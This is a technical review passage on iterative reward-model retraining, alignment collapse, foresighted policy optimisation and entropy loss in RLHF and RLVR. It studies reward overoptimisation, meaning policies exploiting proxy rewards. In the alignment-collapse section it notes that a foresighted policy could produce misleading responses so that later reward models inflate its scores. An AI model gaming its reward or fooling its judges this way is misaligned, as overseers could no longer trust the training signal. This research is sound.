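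### How much retraining should help

Gao and colleagues also predicted the benefit of retraining. Suppose developers split a distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds, each starting where the last one ended, and train a new reward model for each. Assume that every new reward model is as good near its own policy as the first was near the original, and that the distances add up. The total gold reward is then

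$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\left(a - b\log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(a - b\log d + b\log k)$$

For the same total distance, retraining adds $b\,d\log k$. The second round adds $0.69\,bd$, the third $0.41\,bd$ and the fourth $0.29\,bd$, so the returns diminish. The formula also implies that $k$ rounds multiply both the distance to the peak and its height by $k$. In the example above, four rounds would move the peak from 20 nats to about 320 and make it four times as high. This growth can't continue forever, and Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail once rounds become very short.

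The doubtful assumption is that each new reward model is as good as the first, since that depends on the new data. A newer result indicates how little sheer quantity can achieve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters in a single round. They varied the number of comparisons $M$ from 600 to 300,000 and found that the largest achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$. In their theory, the gain for a policy limited to a KL divergence of $K$ grows as

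$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

Once $K$ exceeds roughly $\log M$, moving the policy further stops helping and may do harm. Increasing the number of comparisons $M$ from 1,000 to 4,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 10%.

The theory assumes that developers choose which responses to compare without knowing anything about their quality. Retraining on a trained policy's outputs violates this assumption but helps, because more of the comparisons then involve responses that already score highly. Aouad and colleagues leave this case to future work. If repeated rounds do much better than the square-root law allows, it is probably because of which responses people compared rather than how many.

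### Four rounds with a simulated judge

Wolf and colleagues tested retraining over four rounds. Their policy was an open 410-million-parameter Pythia model, and their proxy reward models had 70 million or 160 million parameters. A 7-billion-parameter gold model stood in for human judges. In each round, they collected new comparisons on 1,000 prompts and trained a new proxy from the same starting checkpoint before running PPO. Their results average eight random seeds, except for one configuration that used four.

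In the first round, the gold reward collapsed once the policy had moved about 200 nats from the original model, and it ended below zero. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model kept a positive gold reward even that far away. The gap between proxy and gold reward shrank from round to round. The gains were small after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

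Retraining therefore mostly fixed the problem in this setting. With reset starts, pooling all comparisons so far gave the highest gold reward, especially between 50 and 200 nats. A fixed-size sample from every round did slightly better than the latest comparisons alone, and allowing the sampling to repeat prompts made little difference.

By round four, however, the pooled reward model had four times as much data as the other two. A matched single-round test would need a reward model trained on 4,000 comparisons, all from the original policy, and Wolf and colleagues did not train one. Their latest-only results fill part of this gap, because those reward models were trained on no more data than the first-round model yet led to clearly better policies. The source of the comparisons therefore mattered as well as their number.

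Old comparisons probably also help because a policy that restarts from the original model passes through all the intermediate stages again, and a reward model trained only on the latest responses has little data from the early stages.

Pooling makes reward-model training slower every round, so Wolf and colleagues looked for a faster way to use information from earlier rounds. They kept the old reward models and averaged either their scores or their weights. At 70 million parameters, neither method did better than using only the newest reward model. At 160 million, averaging the scores and training against the lowest score from any of the reward models both nearly matched pooling by the fourth round.

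Retraining without new judgements is much less useful. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes an experiment that repeatedly updated a reward model's output layer on labels from the original reward model. The final policies were only slightly better than those from ordinary reinforcement learning, because the labels repeated what the reward model had already learned. A version that also used information from the policy as it changed gave larger and more consistent gains.

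Average scores can also make a retrained reward model look better than it is. A few responses with very high proxy scores have a large effect on training but a small one on the average. Wolf and colleagues therefore rescaled the proxy and gold scores and compared their whole distributions. In every round, the two distributions diverged again once the policy had changed enough, even where the averages had become close. They diverged fastest in the first round.

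### Restarting or continuing the policy

The success above depended on resetting the policy before each round. When Wolf and colleagues instead started each round from the previous round's policy, the policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. When they reset the policy and sampled comparisons the same way, results improved every round.

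The KL penalty is unlikely to explain this difference. In the continued chain, each round's starting policy became the new reference, which in principle allows the kind of drift calculated for moving references. But the penalty constrained both chains only weakly. Its coefficient was 0.0001, so a policy 200 nats from its reference lost only 0.02 points of reward.

A simpler explanation is that the continued policy kept the damage from earlier rounds. It also trained for up to 24,000 PPO steps, while each reset policy trained for only 6,000. Wolf and colleagues did not run a single round of 24,000 steps, so the experiment doesn't show that dividing the training into rounds caused the failure. New reward models still could not repair a badly overoptimised policy, perhaps because it had lost too much entropy to produce better alternatives.

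Gao and colleagues' prediction is also weakest here. Their formula describes a continued chain, in which every round adds distance, and predicts higher gold reward at every step, but Wolf and colleagues' continued chain got worse. The assumption most likely to have failed is that each round begins with a healthy policy and an equally good reward model. In this chain the first round had already gone past the peak, so stopping that round earlier might have changed the outcome.

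Wolf and colleagues got better results from a compromise, in which they started some rounds from a blend of the weights from before and after the previous round's training. These policies improved steadily on average, and the larger reward models helped them considerably, but blending could not recover the seeds that had overoptimised most. Resets remained the most reliable choice, although they give each policy only one round of training in which to use everything the reward model has learned.

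*NOVA* (2026), a theoretical study of using AI for discovery, finds that a model retrained on its own accepted outputs can stop exploring options it originally had some chance of producing. Keeping a permanent share of a fixed base distribution prevents this. The setting is not RLHF, but the result supports keeping part of the training loop tied to the original model.

### Stable but wrong

Even if repeated retraining converges, the resulting reward model may be bad. The theory of performative prediction studies models that change the data they later learn from. Wolf and colleagues apply it to RLHF, calling a reward model *performatively stable* if optimising a policy against it and retraining on that policy's responses produces the same reward model. Retraining is guaranteed to converge to such a reward model under certain conditions, one of which is that a small change in the reward model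 causes only a small change in the policy's outputs. PPO generally does not satisfy that condition.

A stable policy is not necessarily a good one, as a small example shows. Let $y$ be the amount of detail in an answer. People rate answers as $U(y)=10\,e^{-0.3(y-3)^2}$, so three units of detail earn the top rating of 10. The reward model can only represent a straight line, $r(y)=wy$. The policy maximises $wy-0.1y^2$, where the second term stands in for the KL penalty, so it always chooses $y=5w$.

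If $w$ starts at 0.6, the policy writes perfect answers with $y=3$. The reward model predicts a rating of 1.8 but people give 10, so retraining raises $w$, and the policy adds detail. This continues until $y$ is about 4.7, where the predicted and actual ratings are both about 4.4. The reward model now makes no error on any response in its newest training data, so further retraining changes nothing, and the policy's answers keep getting less than half their original rating.

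The example simplifies a proof in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) for a linear reward model in many dimensions. In the proof, all the policy's outputs lie along one line, so each retraining step changes the length of the reward model's weight vector but not its direction. The system can converge to a point past the best output on that line, and the best output overall may not be on the line.

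*The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (2024) also shows that retraining can stabilise without reaching the best solution. In a simple regression problem, retraining reaches the best solution if deployment shifts only the average of the data. If deployment also changes the spread of the data, retraining settles on a worse solution, and with limited samples it may not settle at all. Optimising a policy usually changes both the average and the spread.

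### Alignment collapse

Gauthier and colleagues explain what ordinary training leaves out by treating the loop as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds. The policy, with parameters $\theta$, is the leader. The reward model is the follower: its retrained parameters $\phi^*(\theta)$ are whatever fits the judgements of that policy's responses best. If $J(\theta,\phi)$ is the usual RLHF objective, expected reward minus the KL penalty, then the effect of a small change in the policy is

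$$\nabla_\theta F = \underbrace{\nabla_\theta J}_{\text{usual term}} + \underbrace{\left(\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_\phi J}_{\text{parameter steering}}, \qquad F(\theta)=J(\theta,\phi^*(\theta))$$

The first term treats the reward model as fixed. The second accounts for how a changed policy generates different data, which leads to a different reward model and different scores. PPO and similar algorithms use only the first term.

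In the example about detail, the usual term is zero at the stable point, so it doesn't move the policy. The steering term there is about −5.3, which pushes strongly towards less detail, because less detailed answers would earn better ratings and the retrained reward model would reflect those ratings. A policy that followed the sum of the two terms would settle at $y\approx2.9$, with a rating of almost 10.

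Gauthier and colleagues show that following both terms is equivalent to ordinary training on a different reward:

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r_{\phi^*}(x,y) + \big\langle \bar g,\; \mathcal I(x,y)\big\rangle, \qquad \mathcal I(x,y) = -H^{-1}\nabla_\phi \ell(x,y;\phi^*)$$

Here $r_{\phi^*}(x,y)$ is the retrained reward model's score for response $y$ to prompt $x$, and the loss $\ell$ is its error on that response. The gradient $\nabla_\phi\ell$ is the direction of parameter change that increases the error fastest, and the minus sign reverses it because retraining reduces error. $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the reward model's total loss. Multiplying by its inverse moves the parameters further in directions where the loss is flat and less far where it curves steeply.

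Together these make up the *influence* $\mathcal I$, the change in the reward model's parameters when the policy produces a response slightly more often. The vector $\bar g$ is the average of $\nabla_\phi r_\phi$ over the policy's responses, which is the direction of parameter change that would raise their average score fastest. The inner product of $\mathcal I$ and $\bar g$ is positive if producing more of a response would lead the reward model to score the policy's responses higher on average, and negative if it would lead to lower scores.

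Gauthier and colleagues call the failure that follows from ignoring the second term *alignment collapse*. Training shifts the policy towards responses that the reward model overrates. Retraining the reward model may correct those scores, but by then the policy has moved, and the next update pushes it towards another overrated region. The reward model also learns less and less about responses that the policy has stopped producing. If it has too few parameters to fit everything, correcting one error can create or restore another.

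The proposed steering term carries a risk because it favours whatever raises the reward model's future scores, which is not always what people want. In Gauthier and colleagues' theory, the labels come from the true utility, so raising future scores usually requires better responses. The theory's guarantee depends on the accuracy of those labels. If the judges can be fooled, a policy trained with foresight could gain by producing misleading responses that train the next reward model to give inflated scores.

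### A correction that is practical to compute

The exact steering term requires inverting an enormous matrix. *Foresighted policy optimisation*, or FPO, replaces it with an approximation that looks at each response separately. With a squared-error loss, the correction is

$$-\gamma\,\big(r_\phi(x,y)-U(x,y)\big)\,\|\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y)\|^2$$

where $U$ is the true utility and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the correction. Overrated responses lose reward and underrated ones gain it, with larger changes where the reward model's score is more sensitive to its parameters.

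In a toy test, the policy chose ten numbers, and the true utility peaked at one particular combination. The reward model was a neural network with two layers of 32 units, trained on the policy's latest 50 outputs. Over 4,000 rounds, the standard method moved towards the best combination and then drifted away, while FPO reached it. The results held across five random seeds.

Either of two changes made the standard method work without FPO. Enlarging both layers to 256 units largely removed the collapse. Keeping the full history of outputs brought the policy close to the best combination even with the small network, although increasing the memory from 50 outputs to 500 was not reliably enough. The example about detail suggests why these changes helped. A reward model can learn that 4.7 units of detail is too many if its training data still includes how well people rated answers with three units,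 and if it can represent a curve instead of a straight line.

The true utility is normally unknown, so Gauthier and colleagues also devised a version that doesn't need it when selecting responses. This lookahead version compares the reward model's scores before and after its latest update. If a response's score fell, the method treats the response as overrated and reduces its reward further. In the language model test described below, this guess had the right sign about 93% of the time.

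### The language model test

Gauthier and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model, for 500 rounds. In each round, the policy wrote eight responses to one prompt, and the method being tested selected one for the policy to learn from. The reward model learned from a comparison between that response and one from a frozen model. The policy and reward model updated their weights after every four prompts. The final policies then answered the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and another language model judged the answers in pairs.

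| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with access to the true preferences, against standard | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO, against standard | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| FPO with access to the true preferences, against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The first result is hard to attribute to foresight alone, because the squared-error correction adds information about the true utility to the proxy score. Suppose one response has a proxy score of 8 and a true utility of 5, and another has a proxy score of 6 and a true utility of 7. If $\gamma\|\nabla_\phi r_\phi\|^2$ equals 1, the correction changes their scores to exactly 5 and 7. The language model test used a version of the correction for pairs of responses, which also used the true preferences when selecting responses, while the standard method did not.

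Those "true preferences" came from a frozen copy of the policy's starting model, and they rated each response by its likelihood under that model. The correction therefore favoured responses typical of the original model, much as a stronger KL penalty would. It also seems to have encouraged caution. In the published examples, the policy trained with it declined to say what percentage of the brain people use, and whether any vaccines permanently modify DNA. The judge had instructions to penalise confident falsehoods, so such refusals could win comparisons without being very informative.

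The lookahead version gives a fairer comparison because, like the standard method, it selected responses without using the true preferences. Its advantage was small. Nearly half the comparisons were ties, and the reported $p$-value of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test; a two-sided test would give 0.057. All these results come from a single random seed.

The test also does not measure decline over rounds, because Gauthier and colleagues compared only the final policies with one another. Standard training may have made the model worse, left it unchanged or improved it less than FPO did. Testing the starting model and some intermediate checkpoints on the same questions would have distinguished these possibilities. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, were close to 49% for all three final models, so any differences did not extend to general ability.

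### Why one experiment improved and the other collapsed

Wolf and colleagues found that retraining reduces overoptimisation, while Gauthier and colleagues found that it can leave a policy stuck or drifting. Differences in their set-ups explain much of the disagreement.

| Experiment | Reward model | Data kept | Policy start | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf and colleagues, pooled | New each round | All comparisons | Original model | Improves, then levels off |
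| Wolf and colleagues, continued | New each round | Fixed-size sample | Last policy | At or below zero in rounds 3 and 4 |
| Gauthier and colleagues, toy | Small, trained further | Latest 50 outputs | Last policy | Drifts away from the best output |
| Gauthier and colleagues, larger network | Large, trained further | Latest 50 outputs | Last policy | Collapse largely disappears |
| Gauthier and colleagues, full history | Small, trained further | All outputs | Last policy | Approaches the best output |

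Collapse occurred in the toy setup when the reward model was small and trained only on the newest data, and the policy was never reset between rounds. Using a larger reward model or keeping the old data was enough to prevent most of the damage. Wolf and colleagues' best configuration pooled data across rounds and reset the policy at the start of each one. The Llama test had the conditions that make collapse likely: the policy carried over from one round to the next, the reward model was trained only on the newest comparisons, and only its final layer could change.

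Even with a good reward model, a continued start may be less safe for language models than the toy results might suggest. In the toy, the policy passed close to the best output early on, so the full history contained evidence of where to return, and the policy's random variation followed a preset schedule. A language model has far more possible responses, and its responses can become less varied during training until it no longer produces the better ones. An informative next experiment would repeat Wolf and colleagues' continued chain with pooled data and larger reward models, and stop each round before the gold reward falls.

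Which responses are compared also matters. Wolf and colleagues drew both responses in a pair from the current policy, so a habit shared by every response, like the bullet points in the earlier example, would go unjudged. Gauthier and colleagues paired each new response with one from a frozen model, so a habit that only the policy had would still be visible. Developers can get a similar benefit by including responses from older checkpoints or different models, as Meta did for Llama 3.

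### Retraining on interactions with users

Both experiments used judges whose standards never changed, whereas users of a deployed system adapt to it, and their behaviour determines what data developers can collect. If a chatbot answers legal questions badly, for example, users may stop asking them or learn to phrase them in a way that works. The next round of training data would then contain few examples of the original problem.

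*Failure Modes in AI Retraining Dynamics* (Banihashem, Collina and colleagues, ICML 2026) models this process mathematically. In the model, users adjust their behaviour strategically, their prompts only partly reveal what they want, and the developer retrains "greedily", choosing what looks best on current data without trying alternatives to learn more about them. The model assumes that the AI system and its users have the same objective, so any failure comes from the learning process rather than a conflict of interests.

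Banihashem and colleagues prove that retraining can fail in two ways. In every problem their model covers, the system has some chance of stopping at an outcome worse than the best available one because it explored too little. In some problems, retraining can also end at a strictly worse outcome than it started with. These problems are not rare special cases that a slight change in the settings would remove.

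The policy in the example about detail had the second outcome, with its rating falling from 10 to 4.4, although the cause there was a reward model too simple for the task. In Banihashem and colleagues' model, the problem is a lack of ratings for responses that users never saw, which a larger reward model can't fix. Showing some users answers from older or deliberately varied models would provide the missing ratings, but those users would sometimes get a worse answer.

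## Loss of entropy and of variety in answers

Alignment training tends to narrow the range of a model's answers, and each round takes its data from the range the previous round left. Researchers have studied this narrowing mostly in mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answers, so a faulty reward model need not confound the results.

### How rewarding success narrows the next samples

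Suppose a model can use two methods to solve mathematics problems. Method A works on 80% of the problems and method B on the other 20%. The model can't identify which method a problem needs, and it initially uses A 70% of the time. Each round of expert iteration trains the model on its own correct solutions until it uses each method as often as the method appears in those solutions.

In the first round, 56% of the samples are correct solutions by method A (0.8 × 0.7) and 6% are correct solutions by method B (0.2 × 0.3). Method A therefore supplies 90% of the training data. Every round multiplies the odds of using A by four, the ratio of the two success rates:

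| | Share using method A | Entropy of the choice | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70% | 0.61 nats | 62% | 99.9% |
| Round 1 | 90% | 0.32 | 74% | 96% |
| Round 2 | 97% | 0.12 | 78% | 87% |
| Round 3 | 99.3% | 0.04 | 80% | 82% |

Pass@1 rises because the model makes fewer attempts with method B, which usually fails, but pass@16 falls because the model rarely uses B even on problems that need it. By the third round, sixteen tries have only a 10% chance of including B. The training signal also weakens, as it does when prompts run out, because the model now solves most problems either almost every time or almost never.

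This example passes the matched single-round test. If the developer takes three times as many samples from the starting model and trains once, A still supplies 90% of the correct solutions, and pass@16 stays at 96%. The further loss requires new samples from the updated model. But a reinforcement learning run also draws new samples at every step, so it can lose variety in the same way without a second round. A similar loop can reduce the variety of automated red-team attacks, or remove rare content from models that train on other models' outputs.

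### The same effect, token by token

Many reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program marks each answer right or wrong. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples a group of answers to one problem and gives answer $i$ an *advantage*:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward for that answer. If an answer's advantage is positive, training makes every token in it more likely, and if the advantage is negative, training makes every token less likely.

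The effect on entropy depends on how likely each token already was. A language model gives every possible next token $v$ a raw score $z_v$, then converts the scores into probabilities. For small changes in the scores, entropy at that position changes by

$$\Delta H \approx -\,\mathrm{Cov}_{v\sim\pi}\big(\log \pi(v),\, \Delta z_v\big)$$

Entropy falls when training mostly raises the scores of tokens that were already likely. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, separate four cases:

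| | Token was likely | Token was unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| In a correct answer | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| In a wrong answer | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

A token counts as likely if its probability is above roughly $e^{-H}$, where $H$ is the entropy. This threshold is 78% when entropy is 0.25 nats. Likely tokens make up most of what a model samples, and in a fairly capable model many of them belong to correct answers, so entropy usually falls. Hao and colleagues found that entropy collapsed rapidly when they trained only on correct answers and stayed high when they trained only on wrong ones.

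Low entropy then slows learning, because the answers in a group are more likely to be all right or all wrong, and their advantages are then zero. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) also cites a proof that the size of the policy gradient is at most $2H$, where $H$ is the entropy, so the gradient must approach zero as entropy does.

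### Variety of words, methods and solved problems

Token entropy can come from a choice between two synonyms or between two proofs, so researchers also use more specific measures. They measure variety of wording, for example, as the share of four-word sequences that are distinct. They can measure variety of methods with a classifier that detects whether two solutions take the same approach. They measure *coverage* of hard problems with pass@k at large $k$.

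These measures can move in different directions. Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model with DAPO, a version of GRPO with several changes, one of which helps keep entropy up:

| | Token entropy | Distinct wording | Distinct methods | Pass@1 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DAPO | 0.237 | 0.311 | 0.100 | 43.4% | 73.8% |
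| After 300 steps | 0.251 | 0.308 | 0.096 | 45.6% | 74.6% |
| After 1,200 steps | 0.265 | 0.302 | 0.091 | 47.3% | 76.2% |

Token entropy rose by 12% while the number of distinct methods per problem fell by 9%. Someone who monitored only entropy would have concluded that the model was becoming more varied. Coverage still rose, perhaps because the model carried out the remaining methods more reliably. The changes in variety are small and come from 30 competition problems, whereas the pass rates are averages over five benchmarks.

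Varied wording can also hide a loss of variety in substance. *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (Havrilla, Du and colleagues, 2024) compared solutions both as exact text and as sequences of calculations. After four rounds of expert iteration, the 13-billion-parameter model apparently never wrote the same solution twice, but the variety of its calculations had peaked after two rounds.

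Coverage can count a problem as solved when the model only guessed a short answer by luck in one of 64 tries. A stricter measure counts only the problems for which the model finds several different correct solutions.

### Entropy and accuracy within a single run

The best-known measurements of entropy collapse follow the steps within one reinforcement learning run. They don't compare rounds. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, fitted the following relation between entropy $H$ and validation score $R$:

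$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the data but barely on the algorithm. If $a$ is 0.3 and $b$ is 0.8, for example, the score is 25% at an entropy of 0.6 nats, 40% at 0.3 and 50% at zero. Entropy can't go below zero, so the score can't exceed $b-a$.

Cui and colleagues trained eleven open models from four families with three algorithms and no KL penalty. After 200 gradient steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy had fallen by 73% and the models had made 76% of their eventual gains in score. The fitted curve relating score to entropy also implies that a model that starts at 0.3 nats and loses 73% of its entropy should make 76% of the gain available to it. When fitted to only the first 36 steps, the curve predicted scores over the next 200 steps with a typical error of about 1%.

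This prediction is impressive, but it doesn't prove that models must lose entropy to become more accurate. Entropy and accuracy both move steadily in one direction during a run, so a smooth curve could fit them even if neither caused the other. A better test is to keep entropy high and check whether accuracy still rises.

In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with an added reward for entropy. The reward applied whenever entropy fell below its starting level and grew for as long as it stayed there. Entropy dipped, then recovered to around its initial value. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, kept rising and overtook that of an ordinary run, which had levelled off early.

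Cui and colleagues' own method, KL-Cov, also takes models past the ceiling. It applies a KL penalty only to the small fraction of tokens whose updates reduce entropy most. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), a guide to the method in a training library's documentation, KL-Cov kept entropy at more than ten times the level where GRPO's settled. The average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 45.8% to 52.2% for a 32-billion-parameter model, and from 38.6% to 40.6% for a 7-billion-parameter one. The ceiling therefore applies to runs without entropy management, and different training can raise it.

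The relation between entropy and accuracy also varies between tasks. Jin and colleagues trained a model only on mathematics and tracked its other abilities during the run. On a coding benchmark, accuracy rose as entropy fell, with a rank correlation of −0.89. On a test of following instructions, the correlation was +0.63, so the model tended to do worse as entropy fell. On most mathematics benchmarks, the correlation was close to zero.

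Lower entropy also made the model's confidence a less reliable sign that an answer was correct. After GRPO, Jin and colleagues' model gave higher probabilities to both its correct and incorrect answers, and the gap between the two shrank. A reward for entropy reduced this overconfidence, and a penalty on entropy made it worse.

### When higher entropy is a bad sign

Entropy often collapses towards zero, but not always. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports GRPO runs in which entropy started near 0.25, dropped sharply within 50 steps and then approached zero. But *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a DAPO run on an 8-billion-parameter model in which fixing numerical precision problems turned a collapse into a rapid rise. Some reported collapses may therefore result from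 software faults.

A rise in entropy can also be a bad sign. *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (2026) examined runs in which the reward suddenly fell by more than half and stayed low, and found that entropy rose sharply as the reward began to fall. Suppressing the tokens likely to raise entropy the most made training more stable, while suppressing those likely to lower it the most made the reward collapse sooner. *What Broke & Why* describes both problems in one search agent. Entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps in the first version and exploded in a later one.

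Work from 2026 therefore aims to control entropy instead of maximising it. Chen, Shi and colleagues argue for high entropy early in a run, for exploration, and lower entropy later, for reliability. One of their schedules lets entropy swing between a floor of 20% of its initial value and an upper limit that falls over time. They report that this and two other schedules reduced collapse and improved scores on several benchmarks. *How Entropy Shapes RL Performance* recommends a steady decline from about 0.6 to 0.2, although its interactive curves are simulations.

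Researchers also disagree about how well the theory predicts individual updates. Cui and colleagues report that their covariance formula matches the measured changes in entropy. Hao and colleagues compared that formula's estimates with the actual changes token by token and found correlations of 0.05 or less, against about 0.4 for their own formula. They attribute the low correlations to the assumption that all prompts in a batch have the same entropy. Both groups could be right, because errors at individual tokens can cancel in an average.

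### Variety over rounds of expert iteration

In an early study, Havrilla and colleagues recorded the variety of Llama 2 models' solutions to grade-school mathematics problems across rounds. In each round, they sampled up to 96 solutions per question, removed wrong answers and duplicates, and added the rest to the solutions from earlier rounds. They then trained the original model again on the whole collection.

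Accuracy settled within four rounds, or within two if the first samples came from a model that had already trained on human solutions. Variety rose during the first two rounds, when most of the gain in accuracy also occurred. After that, the variety of calculations levelled off or fell slightly, while the larger model's wording kept getting more varied.

These results differ from the simple example, in which variety falls from the beginning. One reason is that a weak model gets better at methods it could not complete before, which adds new correct solutions. The procedure also preserves variety, because removing duplicates stops a common solution from crowding out the others, and pooling keeps solutions that the latest model might no longer write.

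Coverage also improved, with the 7-billion-parameter model's pass@96 at 72% after four epochs of supervised training on human solutions and 80% after expert iteration. Part of this gap arose because supervised training lowered pass@96 from 76% after two epochs to 72% after four, even as accuracy on a single try rose from 36% to 41%. The number of distinct correct solutions per question also fell, from 3.7 to 2.9. Extra passes over a fixed dataset can evidently reduce variety even without repeating the loop.

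Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *B-STAR*, tested a faster loop with continued starts. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model for nine rounds of 500 steps on the MATH benchmark, sampling 32 solutions per problem each time. The variety of equations in the correct solutions fell dramatically when the only filter was a correct final answer. Their results for several methods show how coverage differs from accuracy:

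| Method | Pass@1 | Pass@32 | At least 4 distinct correct solutions in 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training on human solutions | 17.0% | 60.8% | 31.2% |
| Reset start each round | 22.8% | 60.0% | 33.6% |
| Iterative fine-tuning, usually in longer rounds | 24.2% | 63.4% | 38.2% |
| Nine short rounds, continued start | 23.0% | 57.2% | 38.2% |
| The same, with a reward model for steps | 23.2% | 62.6% | 39.2% |
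| B-STaR | 27.8% | 67.2% | 42.2% |

After nine short rounds, the model found several correct solutions to more problems than the supervised model did, but there were also more problems for which it found none. It had improved on problems within its ability and could no longer solve some that it had barely been able to solve before. This loss doesn't appear on every benchmark. The same method raised pass@32 from 43.5% to 45.8% on a coding benchmark and hardly changed it on grade-school mathematics.

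The table shows that training on a model's own solutions can raise coverage, so the drop in coverage after nine short rounds was avoidable. It doesn't isolate the effect of repetition, because it has no single-round run with the same amount of self-generated data and the methods differ in more than the number of rounds.

### Self-improvement reversal

In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) use *self-improvement reversal* to mean a rise in accuracy accompanied by declines elsewhere. They compared three kinds of continued training on three open models: supervised fine-tuning on correct answers, DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect answers, and alternation between the two. The first round always used solutions from the original dataset. Accuracy generally rose in later rounds, then levelled off or fell slightly after four or five.

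Wu and colleagues sampled 50 answers per problem from the Mistral version of each model. Answers became less varied in wording, meaning and equations over the rounds with all three training methods, among both correct and wrong answers. Iterative DPO kept slightly more variety of meaning than supervised fine-tuning.

The methods differed more on unfamiliar problems. On a harder algebra test, models trained on grade-school mathematics became less accurate over the rounds with supervised fine-tuning and with alternation, but more accurate with iterative DPO. Losing variety therefore doesn't always make a model generalise worse.

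Wu and colleagues are less optimistic about DPO. They found that the accuracy gap between the easiest and hardest algebra problems widened, and concluded that DPO improved performance on simple problems at the expense of complex ones. But a wider gap does not by itself show that the model got worse at hard problems. Their measure divides the gap by accuracy on the easiest problems, so it can grow while accuracy rises on both. For example, if accuracy rises from 50% to 60% on the easiest problems and from 10% to 11% on the hardest, the measure rises from 0.80 to 0.82.

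They also checked whether the later models could solve anything new. For each round, they collected the test problems that the new model solved and the first-round model had missed, then gave the first-round model up to 64 tries at each. It solved nearly all of them. This suggests that the later rounds mostly made existing abilities more reliable, as in the example with methods A and B. The evidence is weak for the multiple-choice test in their set, because the model could find the right answer through 64 varied guesses without understanding the problem.

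### Rounds that increased accuracy and variety

Punjwani and Goldblum's study gives the clearest evidence that repeated rounds of training need not reduce variety. Their method, ExpDis, uses separate copies of the model for exploration and for ordinary training. An *explorer* gets extra reward for correct but unusual solutions. A filter then keeps the shortest suitable solution to each problem, up to 500 per round. A *student* trains on these solutions, then on ordinary reinforcement learning with no reward for novelty.

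The student then becomes the starting point for the next round's explorers and student. Over four rounds, the students' accuracy, token entropy and variety of methods rose on average across three small models, while their variety of wording fell. The gains came even though each round continued from the last, which might be expected to accumulate losses.

The gains extended to coverage. With the 1.7-billion-parameter model, one round of ExpDis reached a pass@1 of 48.9% and a pass@64 of 77.8%. Spreading the same 300 reinforcement learning updates over several rounds and several explorers raised these to 51.8% and 83.0%. Both versions beat DAPO trained with four times as many updates.

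Each extra round also added supervised training on the explorers' solutions, so the compared runs differed in how much of that training they received. At this small budget, gains began to reverse beyond about four rounds and three explorers. The Qwen models in the study had learned from larger models that had already gone through reinforcement learning, so they may have lost much of their variety beforehand, which could explain why ordinary DAPO did not reduce coverage. Punjwani and Goldblum note a wider dispute, in which some researchers find that base models overtake trained ones at large $k$ and others find that long training lets models solve new problems.

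### What each remedy preserves

Many remedies act on individual tokens. PPO, GRPO and similar algorithms limit how far the updates on one batch can push a token's probability, usually to between 0.8 and 1.2 times its old value. A token at 1% can then reach only about 1.2%, even if a rare correct solution depended on it. DAPO's *clip-higher* raises the upper limit to about 1.28. Chen, Shi and colleagues give rare tokens more room to change than common ones.

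Xu and colleagues instead balance the updates directly. They estimate how much each token's update will raise or lower entropy, then weaken the group with the larger total effect and strengthen the other until the totals match. If the entropy-lowering updates total three times the entropy-raising ones, the method multiplies the entropy-lowering updates by 0.5 and the entropy-raising ones by 1.5. Xu and colleagues report more stable entropy and better scores on mathematics benchmarks.

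Token-level techniques preserve uncertainty, but that uncertainty may appear in the wording of answers rather than in the methods used to reach them. DAPO already includes one such technique, clip-higher, yet training with DAPO still reduced the variety of solution methods in Punjwani and Goldblum's runs. Adding a novelty reward directly to DAPO made wording and answers more varied, but it slightly lowered mathematics scores and damaged general abilities that the reward did not measure.

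Limiting how many correct solutions to each problem enter the training data can protect coverage. In the example with methods A and B, suppose the developer draws sixteen solutions per problem and keeps only one correct solution for each. Method A's share then settles at about 80%. Pass@16 stays above 99%, but pass@1 stops at 68% instead of rising to 80%. The limit also keeps easy problems from dominating the data merely because the model solves them more often.

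Zeng and colleagues manage the same trade-off by changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random the samples are, and the reward score that a solution needs to enter training. Before each round, B-STaR picks the settings with the highest average *balance score* on a small set of problems:

$$\min\left(\frac{n'}{n^*},\,1\right)\cdot\frac{n'}{n}$$

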